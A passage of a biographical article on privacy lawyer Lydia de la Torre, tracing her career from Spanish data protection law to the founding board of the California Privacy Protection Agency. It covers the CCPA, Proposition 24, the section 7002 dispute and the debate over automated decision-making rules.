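# Lydia de la Torre: privacy lawyer, law teacher and founding board member of the California Privacy Protection Agency

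## From Spanish data protection to California privacy law, 1995 to 2021

Lydia de la Torre is a lawyer and law teacher, qualified in both Spain and California, who specialises in personal data law. From 2021 to 2024 she sat on the founding board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first US regulator devoted solely to privacy. She had worked with European rules two decades before California passed a comparable law, and she later helped write the regulations under that law. Her public statements are therefore unusually direct evidence of how a lawyer trained in one system judges the other.

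### Madrid and the law of 1992

De la Torre earned her law degree at the Complutense University of Madrid in 1995 and a master's degree in European Union tax law a year later, according to Santa Clara Law's faculty page *Lydia F. de la Torre*. Most details of her early career come only from her own account, given in an interview with a fellow privacy lawyer, Mitchell (2024), *Spotlight on Professor Lydia de la Torre*. She wanted to work for Arthur Andersen, the accounting and consulting group, which then also had a law firm in Spain. She enrolled in the tax master's that Andersen offered and joined the law firm in 1996. Shortly afterwards it merged with Garrigues, a leading Spanish firm. The merger enlarged the corporate practice and let her move from tax law into corporate work, where she volunteered for any deal involving new technology.

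The laws governing such deals included the LORTAD, a 1992 Spanish statute on automated data processing. It predated the European Union's first directive on the subject by three years and created a national supervisory authority, the AEPD. De la Torre recalls that the partners at her firm did not quite know what to do with the law, which left room for her and another senior associate to become the firm's leading advisers on compliance. An earlier Santa Clara Law page, *Lydia de la Torre*, dates her start in the field to 1997.

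The difficulty was partly the vocabulary. "Processing", "controller" and "processor" were new terms in Spanish law, and they are still central to European data protection. Processing covers practically anything an organisation does with information about people, including storing it. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A clinic that keeps patient files is a controller, and the company that hosts those files on its servers is a processor. Most of the legal duties fall on the controller, so a lawyer in this field often has to begin by working out which of two companies is which, based on the facts rather than on what the companies call themselves.

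The LORTAD also required organisations to tell people what they did with their data. Privacy notices did not yet exist, so de la Torre had no model to follow, and she remembers spending long days working out where to put the disclosure.

She also insists that nobody in Spain regarded the Spanish law as a privacy law. In her account, the Spanish constitution protects privacy and data protection as separate fundamental rights. Privacy shields a person's private life from intrusion, while data protection governs what organisations may do with information about people, whether or not it is secret. Its purpose is to stop computers from eroding people's other rights, including privacy. For example, a bank that rates a customer on facts the customer freely gave it has not intruded on the customer's private life, but the customer may still want to see the record and correct it. De la Torre described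 the LORTAD to Mitchell as "limiting how computers are allowed to 'think' about us humans". European Union law makes a similar distinction. *Data Protection as a Fundamental Right*, a textbook chapter from the University of Groningen, describes data protection as closely linked to privacy but distinct from it, with a more specialised role.

### A second career in California

De la Torre moved to the United States in 2001. By her account, she could not practise law there because she held only a Spanish licence, and she could not afford an American law school. She worked as a court interpreter and taught interpretation at a local university. National Hispanic University gave her a faculty award in 2006 for teaching legal translation and interpretation, which supports her account of teaching.

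She then learned that her Spanish licence qualified her to sit the California bar examination without an American law degree. She prepared with a private tutor, Judith Saucedo, rather than at a school, and passed in 2010. California admitted her in 2011, a date confirmed by *Lydia de la Torre*, a profile from Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm where she later worked. To get back into technology work, she took a second master's degree, in intellectual property, at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley, which names her its master's student of the year for 2012–13. The university dates the degree to 2013 and Squire Patton Boggs to 2014, but the university is more likely to be right about its own degree.

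She went from Santa Clara to the privacy team at eBay and later to the one at PayPal. The earlier Santa Clara page also lists Intuit and HP among the companies she served as privacy counsel or consultant. This part of her career has the thinnest public record, as one would expect of in-house legal work. It left her convinced that most in-house privacy staff care deeply about privacy and work hard to steer their employers towards responsible handling of data, "contrary to what some believe", as she told Mitchell.

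In 2017 she returned to Santa Clara as its first privacy fellow, under Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law. The fellowship lasted until 2019 and gave her time to pursue a long-standing interest in the privacy laws of the American states, particularly California. She also taught comparative privacy law and co-directed the school's Privacy Law Certificate, which had launched in 2014 as the first of its kind in the country. Vogel, in the school's magazine in 2020, lists her course's subject among the certificate's compulsory courses. According to Goldman's *Employment Outcomes for Privacy Law Certificate Earners at Santa Clara Law* (2018), students had to take five privacy-related courses, work in the field, pass a professional certification and publish a paper. Only 21 students had completed the certificate by 2018.

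Employers were eager to hire such graduates. Goldman attributed much of the demand to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 and applied to many American companies. De la Torre noticed that students who were the first in their families to attend college were missing out on these jobs, often because they had no access to the work experience that led to them. She argued that, as a result, privacy lawyers do not resemble the public they are supposed to protect and are worse at spotting bias in automated systems.

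### From ballot initiative to statute

Her fellowship began just before California passed its own privacy law. In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, head of the campaign Californians for Consumer Privacy, proposed a ballot initiative, a measure that voters would decide directly. It gathered more than 600,000 signatures, according to *California's Proposition 24*, an analysis by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The legislature then offered Mactaggart a bargain and unanimously passed its own bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), on 28 June 2018, and he withdrew the initiative.

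The CCPA gave Californians the right to know what information businesses collect about them and who they sell or disclose it to, to get a copy, to have it deleted, and to forbid its sale. A business needs consent before selling information about children under 16.

De la Torre was in touch with the campaign almost from the start, but she did not support the initiative. She told Mitchell this was because its access rights were too limited and its private right of action was too broad. A private right of action lets individuals sue a business themselves instead of waiting for a public authority to act. She backed the measure once its terms changed in 2018, before the legislature passed it.

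She did not elaborate, but the initiative and the statute show what she probably had in mind. Under the initiative, according to Hunton's *California Ballot Initiative to Establish Disclosure and Opt-Out Requirements*, people could ask for the categories of information that a business had sold or disclosed. Someone might learn that a company had passed on "location data" without seeing the data. The statute added access to the information itself. Mactaggart told the United States Senate's judiciary committee that the bill "lessened" the right to sue but kept a substantial part of it. A person who had helped to revise the initiative was blunter, telling The Markup, a technology news outlet, that the condition of the deal was to "get rid of the private right of action". Mactaggart's account is closer to the statute, which lets consumers sue over certain data breaches and leaves other enforcement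 to the state.

The final law partly addressed both of her objections, though nothing on record shows that she caused the changes. Her supervisor, Eric Goldman, was much less impressed with the law. In *An Introduction to the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, Goldman (2018) criticized the legislature for deliberating for only a week and called the law "insanely complicated, and poorly drafted".

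### Her comparison of the CCPA and the GDPR

Within months of the vote, she published a guide to the new law for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the field's main professional body. It was part of a series comparing national laws with the GDPR, including those of Brazil, China and Japan (IAPP, 2018). Companies had just spent heavily on European compliance and wanted to know how much of that work they could reuse in California. In the guide, *GDPR matchup*, de la Torre advised them not to assume they could reuse any of it. The CCPA was "not modeled after the GDPR", and a company that complied with one could easily breach the other.

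She began by translating the terms. A "consumer" in California is what Europeans call a data subject, the person the data describe. A "business" is a for-profit controller that, under the 2018 text, had annual revenue above $25 million, handled the data of 50,000 Californians for commercial purposes, or earned half its revenue from selling personal data. A charity therefore could not be a "business" in California, though it can be a controller in Europe. A "service provider" is a processor with a prescribed kind of written contract.

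The deeper difference is that the GDPR prohibits processing personal data unless the controller has one of six lawful bases, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract, while California allows processing unless a rule forbids it. A California resident could tell a business to stop selling their data, but the business did not have to justify having it.

De la Torre found it just as striking that the CCPA of 2018 contained no general principles. European law has long included them. One is purpose limitation, which means that an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not freely use them for another. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel cannot simply use it to calculate a credit score. She observed that the CCPA put few restrictions on what a business could do internally with the data it held. She thought the state's Attorney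 General, who could issue guidance, might supply the missing principles.

She used a Spanish case to examine the right to deletion. Mario Costeja had asked Google to remove links to an old newspaper notice about his financial troubles, and Europe's highest court ruled for him in 2014. She reasoned that the same claim would fail under the CCPA, because the Californian right covered only data that a business had collected "from" the person making the request, and Google had got the notice from a newspaper. She expected disputes over CCTV footage and data copied from public profiles for the same reason.

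California's law went further than Europe's in some respects. Its definition of personal data included household information and unusual items such as "gait patterns", and, unlike most data protection laws, it was not limited to automated processing. It also set damages for security failures at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or the actual damage if that was higher. A breach involving 100,000 Californians could cost a company $10 million to $75 million in statutory damages, and de la Torre predicted that claimants' lawyers would take an interest.

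She wrote the guide quickly, as a practitioner, about a law that had also been written quickly. She wrote frankly that parts of the disclosure rules contradicted each other so much that a clear reading was impossible. She thought it might be too early to tell whether the CCPA belonged in the same class as the GDPR.

### Proposition 24

After the fellowship, de la Torre joined Squire Patton Boggs as of counsel, a senior post outside the partnership, and continued teaching at Santa Clara. She also edited *Golden Data*, an online publication on data law. In 2020 the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, listed her among California's top cyber lawyers. She had written no scholarly papers on California privacy law, as she pointed out to Mitchell, but Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021) thanked her for her comments in *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*.

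She also wrote an opinion article for *The Mercury News* and the *East Bay Times*, which Santa Clara Law quotes. She wrote that political parties and their consultants routinely merge voter registration records with data from brokers and the census, and score every American on subjects such as immigration, hunting and abortion. She said an "inefficient patchwork of privacy laws" left them mostly unregulated. The CCPA did not solve this problem because it applied only to for-profit businesses.

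Mactaggart's campaign meanwhile proposed a second initiative, Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act. De la Torre sat on the campaign's advisory board. She also made the case for the measure to Spanish-speaking voters in an article in the newspaper *La Opinión*, and the campaign group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, publicised the article in its press releases. Voters approved Proposition 24 on 3 November 2020.

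Proposition 24 seems to fill some of the gaps on her 2018 list. The original CCPA had no principle of data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should collect no more than it needs, and Troutman Pepper's *Data Minimization Under the CCPA* (2024) credits Proposition 24 with adding it. The measure also added purpose limitation. The GDPR limits data to what is "necessary", while the Californian test is whether collection is reasonably necessary and proportionate, a difference of approach that the IAPP's *Top-10 operational impacts of the CPRA* points out. De la Torre had also noted that the CCPA had no category of sensitive data. Proposition 24 added one that covers health, religion, ethnicity, union membership and sexual orientation, much as in Europe, along with precise location and the contents of messages, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra.

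In 2018 de la Torre warned that an elected Attorney General would enforce the law more or less firmly depending on "the political winds". According to another note on JD Supra, Proposition 24 created a separate regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and most of the measure's new rules were to apply from January 2023.

Under Proposition 24, businesses had to offer an opt-out from most personalised advertising, as Marmor and Reynolds (2020) reported in *California Voters Pass Proposition 24*, but the advertising was still lawful until somebody objected. California had adopted several European principles without the general prohibition on processing personal data that underlies them in Europe. In March 2021 Toni Atkins, the leader of the state Senate, appointed de la Torre to the new agency's board. Mactaggart had credited Atkins with helping to pass the 2018 law.

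### Her case against copying Europe

That combination suited her, as she told Mitchell that she did not favour bringing the European framework into American law "wholesale", even though she had made her name by explaining it. Her reasons were more historical than legal. She said the European right to data protection grew out of a reaction to automated data processing in the 1960s and 1970s, when Europeans remembered how the Nazis and other authoritarian governments had used computers to keep track of people. (The Nazi-era machines were actually punched-card tabulators, but this does not affect her argument.) People with such memories have reason to treat the processing of personal data as dangerous in itself.

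In her view, the United States had gained enormously from digital technology, and Americans, unlike Europeans, generally agreed that the state should not restrict it until someone had identified a specific concern. She thought American law should draw on Europe's while staying true to that outlook, and that the CCPA had struck this balance. She called it "revolutionary", the first law to change the worldwide debate since Europe's statutes of the 1980s and 1990s.

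This accurately describes American habits. *The California Consumer Privacy Act*, an article in a technology law journal, likewise observes that earlier American laws mostly aimed at specific problems, such as breach notification, health and financial records, or children's privacy. But consensus is a weaker reason for keeping to the habit, since it shows what legislators have been willing to pass, not whether people are well protected as a result. De la Torre's own article on political data also counts against the habit, because the patchwork she complained of is what a country gets when it legislates one concern at a time.

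Her position is more consistent if a law's scope is considered separately from its default rule. She favours a law that covers the whole economy, as in Europe, but permits data processing unless a rule prohibits it, as in America. She also supports borrowing from Europe on narrower questions. For example, California regulates employees' data and other states do not, so she recommended that lawyers consult guidance from European regulators, who have dealt with the subject for decades.

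De la Torre had been noncommittal about the original CCPA of 2018. The law she called revolutionary five years later was the amended version, which had purpose limitation, minimisation and a dedicated regulator and was much closer to the European model. She hoped Congress would pass a similar federal law, provided it did not override stronger state laws such as California's.

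## On the agency's founding board, 2021 to 2023

### Appointment and first meeting

De la Torre joined a board of five part-time members. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for no more than eight years in a row, and may not take instructions from anyone, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook* (2024). They earn about $100 for each day of official work.

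De la Torre was appointed to the board seat filled by the Senate. She told Mitchell that she had never expected it. She was still applying for US citizenship, and most of her background was in legal practice. She was invited to send in her résumé, then had several remote interviews over three months. The California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021), dated 17 March, described her as an expert on the GDPR. Her new colleagues had different expertise. The chair, Jennifer Urban, taught law at Berkeley, and Angela Sierra had spent 33 years in the state's Department of Justice. Chris Thompson handled government relations for the Los Angeles Olympics, and Vinhcent Le worked on technology and equity at the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group.

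The law bars board members from holding any incompatible occupation. De la Torre concluded that practising at a big firm would create conflicts of interest, so she left Squire Patton Boggs. During a short handover, she took no part in any firm meeting or business that concerned Proposition 24.

The board first met on 14 June 2021, not on 14 July as she says. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) list all five members as present at the June meeting, where de la Torre introduced herself and thanked Atkins for appointing her.

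The agency had no permanent staff at that point, and Urban was doing much of the administrative work herself. De la Torre wanted to hire an executive director and a general counsel as soon as possible. She also asked whether other board members could take on some of Urban's tasks. Philip Laird, a lawyer from another state agency who later became the CPPA's general counsel, promised to research the question. The statute lets the board delegate work to the chair or the executive director between meetings, but not rulemaking or the resolution of enforcement cases. De la Torre based her view of the board's role on the rule against delegating rulemaking.

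### A law firm for non-profits

After leaving Squire Patton Boggs, she founded Golden Data Law, which she calls a "teaching law firm". It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and it pays students and recent graduates to work on real cases under supervision. She had noticed unequal access to such experience at Santa Clara and wanted to remedy it. Judith Saucedo, her former bar examination tutor, joined as academic partner in 2021. The first fellow, Santa Clara graduate Candace Moore, started at the end of that year.

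Her seat on the board barred her from advising any organisation subject to the CCPA, so Golden Data Law served only non-profits, which are exempt. The fellow's work included drafting the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data. In her interview with Mitchell, published in 2024, de la Torre still spoke of only one fellow and hoped to recruit another that year.

### Who should make policy

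De la Torre thought board members should decide policy in public and staff should carry it out and answer for the results. She told Mitchell that in her first year she had concentrated on getting a regular calendar of meetings, because otherwise the staff would make those decisions "behind closed doors". Taking a company board as her model, she also wanted two permanent subcommittees, one to watch the agency's operations and spending and one to direct changes to the regulations, with staff assigned to the board itself.

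California's open-meetings law, the Bagley-Keene Act, makes this harder. Three of the board's five members make a majority, and a majority may discuss board business only at a public meeting, normally with ten days' notice. Two members may meet privately if they only give advice. Laird (2023) recounted in *Board and Agency Policies and Practices* how the board used this rule to get started without staff, dividing the early work among two-member subcommittees. De la Torre served on three: with Urban to plan the first regulations, with Thompson on the rulemaking process, and with Le on new rules, including those on automated decisions.

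By early 2023 the agency had about half of its planned staff. Sierra and Thompson had left the board, and one seat was empty. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaigns for both ballot initiatives, had joined. Laird recommended that the board use subcommittees only for limited tasks with specific products and clear deadlines. Members debated this on 3 March 2023. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) is the best evidence of what de la Torre wanted and who opposed it.

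She would have preferred to wait until the board had five members again. She asked for monthly meetings of three or four hours because some earlier ones had lasted six to eight. She also pointed out that it is easier to cancel a meeting than to arrange one at short notice. Urban leaned towards quarterly meetings, with extra ones as needed, because every meeting requires a minimum amount of staff work. Mactaggart said a quarterly schedule "feels light".

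The sharper disagreement was over the subcommittee on process, which Thompson had left. Urban suggested that staff could now take over most of its work. De la Torre agreed that they could supervise the rulemaking, but the subcommittee had not finished comparing the privacy act with the rules for insurance companies, and she said insurers were waiting for the comparison. She also said the subcommittee had stopped meeting for several weeks because staff were not available to answer its questions. She wanted the board to fill the vacancy and let the subcommittee report on when it would finish.

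Urban objected on legal grounds. If she or Mactaggart took an idea for a new rule to Laird, and Laird then discussed it with the two subcommittee members, three members would in effect have conferred in private. De la Torre replied that the idea should go to the full board, which would be easy if the board met every month. Mactaggart agreed with her. He did not want members to propose rules privately to staff and wait a long time for an answer when four colleagues might tell them at once that the idea was bad.

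The two women agreed more than this suggests. Urban had opened the meeting by saying that she too wanted a regular calendar, and she offered to fill the subcommittee's vacancy herself. De la Torre asked that other members, Mactaggart in particular, get the chance first. De la Torre and Le also persuaded Urban that their subcommittee on new rules should continue and should show the board drafts much earlier than was done for the first set of regulations.

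De la Torre was practical in the budget debate that day. Staff had asked for $10 million, although the statute, with cost-of-living increases, entitled the agency to about $11.18 million. When the discussion became confused, she distinguished the money nobody had requested from the money the agency had requested but not spent, and said there was little use in working out whose fault it was. She also opposed a plan to let the agency's own lawyers argue its cases instead of the Attorney General's, but supported it a few minutes later, once she understood that it covered only administrative hearings and not the courts.

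Her results were mixed. The board adopted Laird's criteria that day, and these fit poorly with permanent subcommittees, which have no deadline. It approved an annual calendar only in December 2024, after she had left, and chose quarterly meetings, with any additional ones on the first Friday of a month where possible. She and Urban share the credit for this predictable calendar, though the meetings were less frequent than she wanted.

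### Against federal preemption

In July 2022 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that would have given all Americans rights over their data but overridden most of California's privacy law. The board called a special meeting for 28 July, where Maureen Mahoney, the agency's deputy director for policy, recommended opposing the bill. Every member who spoke agreed, and De la Torre added arguments that nobody else had made (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Transcription of Recorded Board Meeting*, 2022).

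She accepted that preemption is sometimes necessary, for instance when a business cannot obey both a state law and a federal law. But she said Proposition 24 was designed to be fully compatible with European law. If the federal bill was too, the two American laws could hardly conflict, and there was no reason to override either. She asked Mahoney whether the bill departed from international standards, and Mahoney could not say.

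She also thought that the bill's preemption would greatly reduce or end California's chance of an "adequacy" finding from the European Union, which lets personal data flow freely to places whose laws it judges to protect data about as well as its own. She believed that California had a better chance of such a finding than any American jurisdiction before it. The adequacy argument was her most speculative. The GDPR allows a finding for a territory within a country, but Europe's highest court had struck down the previous transatlantic data-transfer arrangement in 2020, largely because of surveillance by the US government, which California cannot regulate.

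De la Torre's strongest argument was that it was "really unwise" to cancel laws that nobody had identified. The bill would have overridden county and city laws as well as state laws. She asked whether anyone had listed them, and Mahoney did not believe anyone had compiled a full list. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* a month earlier, and de la Torre wanted Congress at least to find out which of these laws protected women seeking reproductive healthcare. Her objection holds however good the federal bill is. Urban took up the objection and added her own example, children trying to escape abuse.

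De la Torre seconded a motion to oppose any federal bill that broadly preempted the CCPA or left Californians with substantially weaker protection. Another motion allowed staff to support a bill that set a minimum and let states go beyond it, which was her position. The board voted unanimously against the federal bill it was considering, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Is there an elephant in the Zoom room?*, and the bill never became law.

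### The dispute over section 7002

At the July meeting, de la Torre had relied on California's compatibility with European law. But during the rulemaking then under way, she told colleagues that section 7002 of the agency's draft regulations, which puts purpose limitation into practice, did not match European law. She kept raising the issue for the rest of her time on the board.

Purpose limitation needs a test, because organisations keep finding new uses for data they already hold. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a controller that wants to reuse data without fresh consent, or a law that permits it, must consider at least five things:

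- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the controller's relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Rule 6.08 of Colorado's privacy rules has a very similar list and adds what an average consumer would expect. If the new purpose is neither necessary to the original one nor compatible with it, the business must ask for consent.

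California splits the question into two tests, both in section 7002. Under subsections (b) and (c), the purpose must be one that consumers would reasonably expect, or another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which the business collected the data. The relevant factors include the relationship with the consumer, the type of data and the strength of the link between the purposes. If the purpose fails this test, subsection (e) requires consent. Under subsection (d), the use must also be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose. The business must weigh the last two European factors (possible harm to consumers and any added safeguards) only in this second test.

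According to de la Torre, the text changed drastically between the draft she and Urban approved in subcommittee and the one that reached the board. She asked for a correction during the formal rulemaking and believed that every member supported her, but the board was trying to finish the package and left the section unchanged. In May 2023, staff included the subject in a list of possible changes they presented to the board. The board did not rank the list and let staff decide what was feasible.

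When the next draft came before the board on 8 March 2024, section 7002 still lacked the change. De la Torre asked why, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the meeting. Laird did not recall the board supporting the idea. Lisa Kim, the agency's senior privacy counsel, did remember it from the previous May, but said the board had never told staff to prioritize it. Kim had drafted the first CCPA regulations while at the Attorney General's office, according to the agency's *About CalPrivacy*.

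De la Torre explained the principle to a newer member, Jeffrey Worthe. She said that a business operating in Europe, Colorado and California should be able to run one test instead of two, and that she could fix the text herself in six hours. Kim doubted that. She said staff had worked on the section and had followed the GDPR as far as a different statute allowed, and that going further would need a briefing and a proper discussion.

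De la Torre then suggested, as a compromise, moving the two factors, harm and safeguards, from the necessity test to the purpose test and leaving the rest unchanged. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, had already approved the wording. The transcriber garbled her citations, but they match points (d) and (e) of Article 6(4) and the fifth and seventh items on Colorado's list.

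Kim answered that the section mirrors the statute and that moving the factors would achieve nothing, because a business has to pass the necessity test for every use, whether the purpose is expected, compatible or based on consent, and so must always consider harm and safeguards. De la Torre replied that a business that fails the purpose test has to go back to the consumer and ask for consent, while one that fails the necessity test risks enforcement but does not have to ask. She considered consent the strongest position a consumer can have.

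For example, suppose a bicycle-hire company records its riders' trips to bill them. Later it wants to use the records to choose sites for new docking stations, and its planners ask for the complete files, including names. The files would show the planners where riders live and who visits a clinic.

Under section 7002 as written, the company first considers the purpose. Planning new stations is closely linked to running the service, so suppose the purpose passes and the company does not need consent. The company then considers necessity. Planners do not need names, the possible harm is serious and there are no safeguards, so the plan fails and the company has to remove the names. If it goes ahead anyway, it breaks the law, but the riders may never find out, and enforcement is up to the state.

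In de la Torre's version, the company considers harm and the lack of safeguards when it assesses the purpose. These could outweigh the close link, and the company would then need every rider's consent before its planners opened the files. If it removed the names first, the purpose would probably pass and the company would not need consent.

A careful company would remove the names under either version, but de la Torre's gives riders a say when a company prefers to keep them. On Kim's reading, though, the existing rule is stricter in one respect, because a use must pass the necessity test even if people have agreed to it. Taking harm and safeguards out of that test would have weakened it. Including the two factors in both tests would have met both concerns, but nobody at the meeting proposed it. Kim appealed to the statute, which requires uses to be necessary and proportionate, but that provision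 does not mention harm or safeguards, so the agency had some freedom over where to put them.

Mactaggart thought the two experts wanted much the same outcome and asked each for a written explanation. De la Torre was reluctant to write hers in her own time without staff help. Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, said his lawyers were in constant contact with Colorado and had already taken a position, and he doubted he could spare them for a second analysis. Urban suggested returning to the question in May, but acknowledged that this would not fully satisfy de la Torre, who had also raised it the previous May.

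De la Torre then asked whether the obstacle was a lack of resources or whether the agency's experts thought she was wrong. Kim said that she "fundamentally" disagreed and that the Californian test already aligned with Colorado's and the GDPR's. That was a stronger claim than Kim had made a few minutes earlier, when she stressed how far the statute differed from European law.

De la Torre said that it would have helped to have this conversation a year earlier, and that the agency should have been more open about its reasons, which were "clearly not resources". She had a point, since the first answer she received that morning was about priorities and staff time. But Kim recalled discussing the difference of opinion with the subcommittee about two years earlier, and offered to resend a legal memo explaining the section, which she said the board had already received. De la Torre did not want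 to delay the rules over the issue. When Mactaggart again asked for even a short written explanation, de la Torre would not commit herself because she was about to leave the board.

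## The automated-decision rules and her vote against them, 2023 to March 2024

The board spent part of its meeting on 8 March 2024 on the dispute over section 7002, but most of that afternoon went to draft rules for software that makes decisions about people. De la Torre had worked on the rules for most of her time in office, and she voted against them.

Proposition 24 required the agency to give Californians a right to opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and a right to learn how businesses use it. The agency also had to require risk assessments for planned uses of data that pose a significant risk. In these assessments, a business weighs the privacy risks of the planned use against its benefits.

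### The drafts of 2023

De la Torre and Le's subcommittee worked with staff on these rules and a third set on cybersecurity audits. The board saw drafts on audits and risk assessments in September 2023 and one on ADMT in December. De la Torre opened the December discussion by explaining that staff had taken over the audit rules, while the subcommittee was still responsible for the risk assessment rules, according to the agency's transcript. The ADMT text was a staff draft that had gone to the board early to save time.

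She led the board through the risk-assessment draft. She had carried out such assessments herself and said they could run to 40 or 80 pages, so she tried to limit the work. She opposed yearly reviews and preferred one every three years, unless a business changed what it did with the data. Le wanted businesses to finish their first assessments within 12 months of the rules taking effect. De la Torre, Mactaggart and Worthe preferred 24 months, which the board kept. She also asked staff to simplify the regular filings, since the agency could demand the full document at any time.

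The ADMT draft was more contentious. It covered any software that made decisions or helped people make them, and Mactaggart said this meant practically all software. A company might have to explain why it had bought one accounting program and not another. De la Torre agreed that the definition was very broad, and suggested either narrowing it or demanding less of the businesses it covered. She thought people were worried about systems that decide things "without transparency or without human intervention", not about technology as such.

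In December she was "very supportive" of regulating systems that make important decisions, but she did not back the draft's definition of the technology. She generally supported the draft's list of such decisions, which included loans, housing, insurance, education, jobs and healthcare, though she had doubts about two items. She found educational "opportunity" unclear and did not expect a refused place on a course to count. She also asked whether the rules would apply when a business chose between rival contractors.

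### What the March draft required

After that meeting, staff revised both texts. Under the new draft, a computing tool that handled personal data counted as ADMT if it carried out a decision, replaced a human decision-maker or served to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", quoted in the law firm Orrick's *CPPA releases latest draft of automated decision-making technology regulation* (2024). A tool "substantially facilitates" a decision if its output is a key factor in a person's decision. Orrick considered this definition broader than September's, but it was narrower than December's, which lacked the word "substantially". The draft exempted everyday tools such as firewalls, spellcheckers, calculators and databases, provided they did not make or substantially facilitate decisions, according to IAPP's *After contentious meeting CPPA moves AI rules forward*.

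Using ADMT was not enough to bring a business under the rules. It also had to use the technology for one of these purposes:

- a significant decision about a person, such as one on a loan, a home, a job, a diploma or medical care
- "extensive profiling", which meant systematically observing people at work, in education or in public, or profiling them for behavioural advertising (advertising based on what they do online)
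- training a system that could make significant decisions, identify individuals, analyse their physical traits or generate deepfakes

All of these also required a risk assessment, as did selling personal data or processing sensitive data. If the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits, the business could not go ahead.

The rules apply, for example, to a property company that scores applicants for its flats from their application forms, if its letting managers rely mainly on the score. The score is then a key factor in the decision, and housing is on the list. Before scoring anyone, the company must tell applicants what the score is for, how the system works, what part a human plays and how to opt out. It cannot score an applicant who opts out at once, and it has 15 business days to stop if they opt out later. An applicant who goes ahead can ask for the score and an explanation of how the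 company used it. If the company turns them down, it must tell them that it used ADMT and that they have a right to this information.

The company could avoid offering the opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a qualified person who could overturn the decision. Another exception covered systems needed solely for security, fraud prevention or safety. A third let employers and schools refuse opt-outs from certain uses, such as hiring and admissions, if they had checked that the system worked and did not discriminate. Behavioural advertising and training had no exceptions.

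### The grading spreadsheet

De la Torre tested the definition of ADMT on her own teaching. The draft exempted spreadsheets but warned businesses not to use them to get round the rules, for example by using formulas to decide which employees to dismiss. She told the board that she graded her students with a spreadsheet that weighted coursework at 70% and participation at 30%. A student with 80 for coursework and 60 for participation would get 74, which would determine the final grade. She asked whether this made her spreadsheet ADMT.

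Urban thought not, because the decision came from the standard de la Torre had chosen and the spreadsheet only did the arithmetic. Le said she would fall below the thresholds anyway, but he still wanted the warning because a company could build an entire machine-learning system in a spreadsheet to escape regulation. De la Torre suggested that the example refer to complex formulas.

She had found a real ambiguity, and Urban's answer does not resolve it, because every scoring formula uses arithmetic to apply a standard that somebody chose. But complexity would have been a poor test. A warehouse that automatically dismisses anyone who packs fewer than 100 boxes an hour uses a very simple formula, and the warning was meant for businesses like that. The stakes and the amount of human judgement matter more. The draft dealt with the stakes separately, in its list of significant decisions, and the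 educational decisions that staff named were admissions, credentials, suspensions and expulsions, not course grades.

### Whether the rules exceeded the agency's powers

Laird explained that a yes vote would only let staff prepare the documents needed for formal rulemaking, including a reason for every provision and an economic analysis. The board would review the package again, probably in July, before deciding whether to open the 45-day public comment period, and it could change the text even after that.

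Mactaggart wanted to start over. He called the definitions "extraordinarily broad" and said that nearly every business the law covered would have to do a risk assessment. He preferred Colorado's approach, which lets a business refuse an opt-out when a human is involved in the decision. California's draft covered such decisions but let businesses avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal.

Le saw little practical difference, except that California would insist on a real chance to appeal. He also regarded an inaccurate or biased decision based on someone's data as a privacy harm. When Mactaggart said the list of significant decisions amounted to the whole economy, Le replied that this was where Californians most needed rights. Neelofer Shaikh, a staff lawyer, pointed out that the CCPA required the agency to regulate ADMT "including profiling", whereas Colorado's law covered only profiling. She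 added that Colorado required risk assessments for profiling even when humans took part.

De la Torre told Mactaggart's camp that copying Colorado would not settle what to do about training, behavioural advertising or workers, because Colorado's law did not address them. She agreed that workers needed protection. She also asked Shaikh to read out Colorado's statute, not just its rules, because she remembered the statute limiting which profiling required an assessment.

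She objected mainly that the agency might exceed the powers voters had delegated to it. Businesses and law firms had been telling the board this for months, and she expected them to sue. Le replied, expressly for the benefit of any future court, that the rules were within the statute and that many of the critics had "a vested interest" in saying otherwise. Laird agreed with Le.

The objection is stronger against the risk-assessment rules than against the ADMT rules. The statute's instruction on ADMT is broad and, unlike the GDPR's equivalent, is not limited to decisions made solely by machines. Its instruction on risk assessments covers only processing that presents a significant risk to privacy or security, and Mactaggart fairly argued that buying ordinary business software may present no such risk. De la Torre did not distinguish between the two sets of rules. She relied more on the volume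 of complaints and on Mactaggart's view than on the text of the statute.

### The weight of Mactaggart's vote

She thought Mactaggart's reading deserved extra weight because "he literally wrote the law", and she would find it very hard to support any view of the agency's powers that he rejected. She also warned that his group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, might well become a party to any lawsuit, and that the agency would struggle to defend rules unless all five board members had voted for them.

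Mactaggart replied, "I don't think I'm that special." Le said that all their votes were equal and that he might vote no himself if the board narrowed the rules to satisfy Mactaggart. Worthe did not think the board needed to be unanimous yet. He expected lawsuits whatever the text said, and the vote that mattered to him was the one to adopt the final rules.

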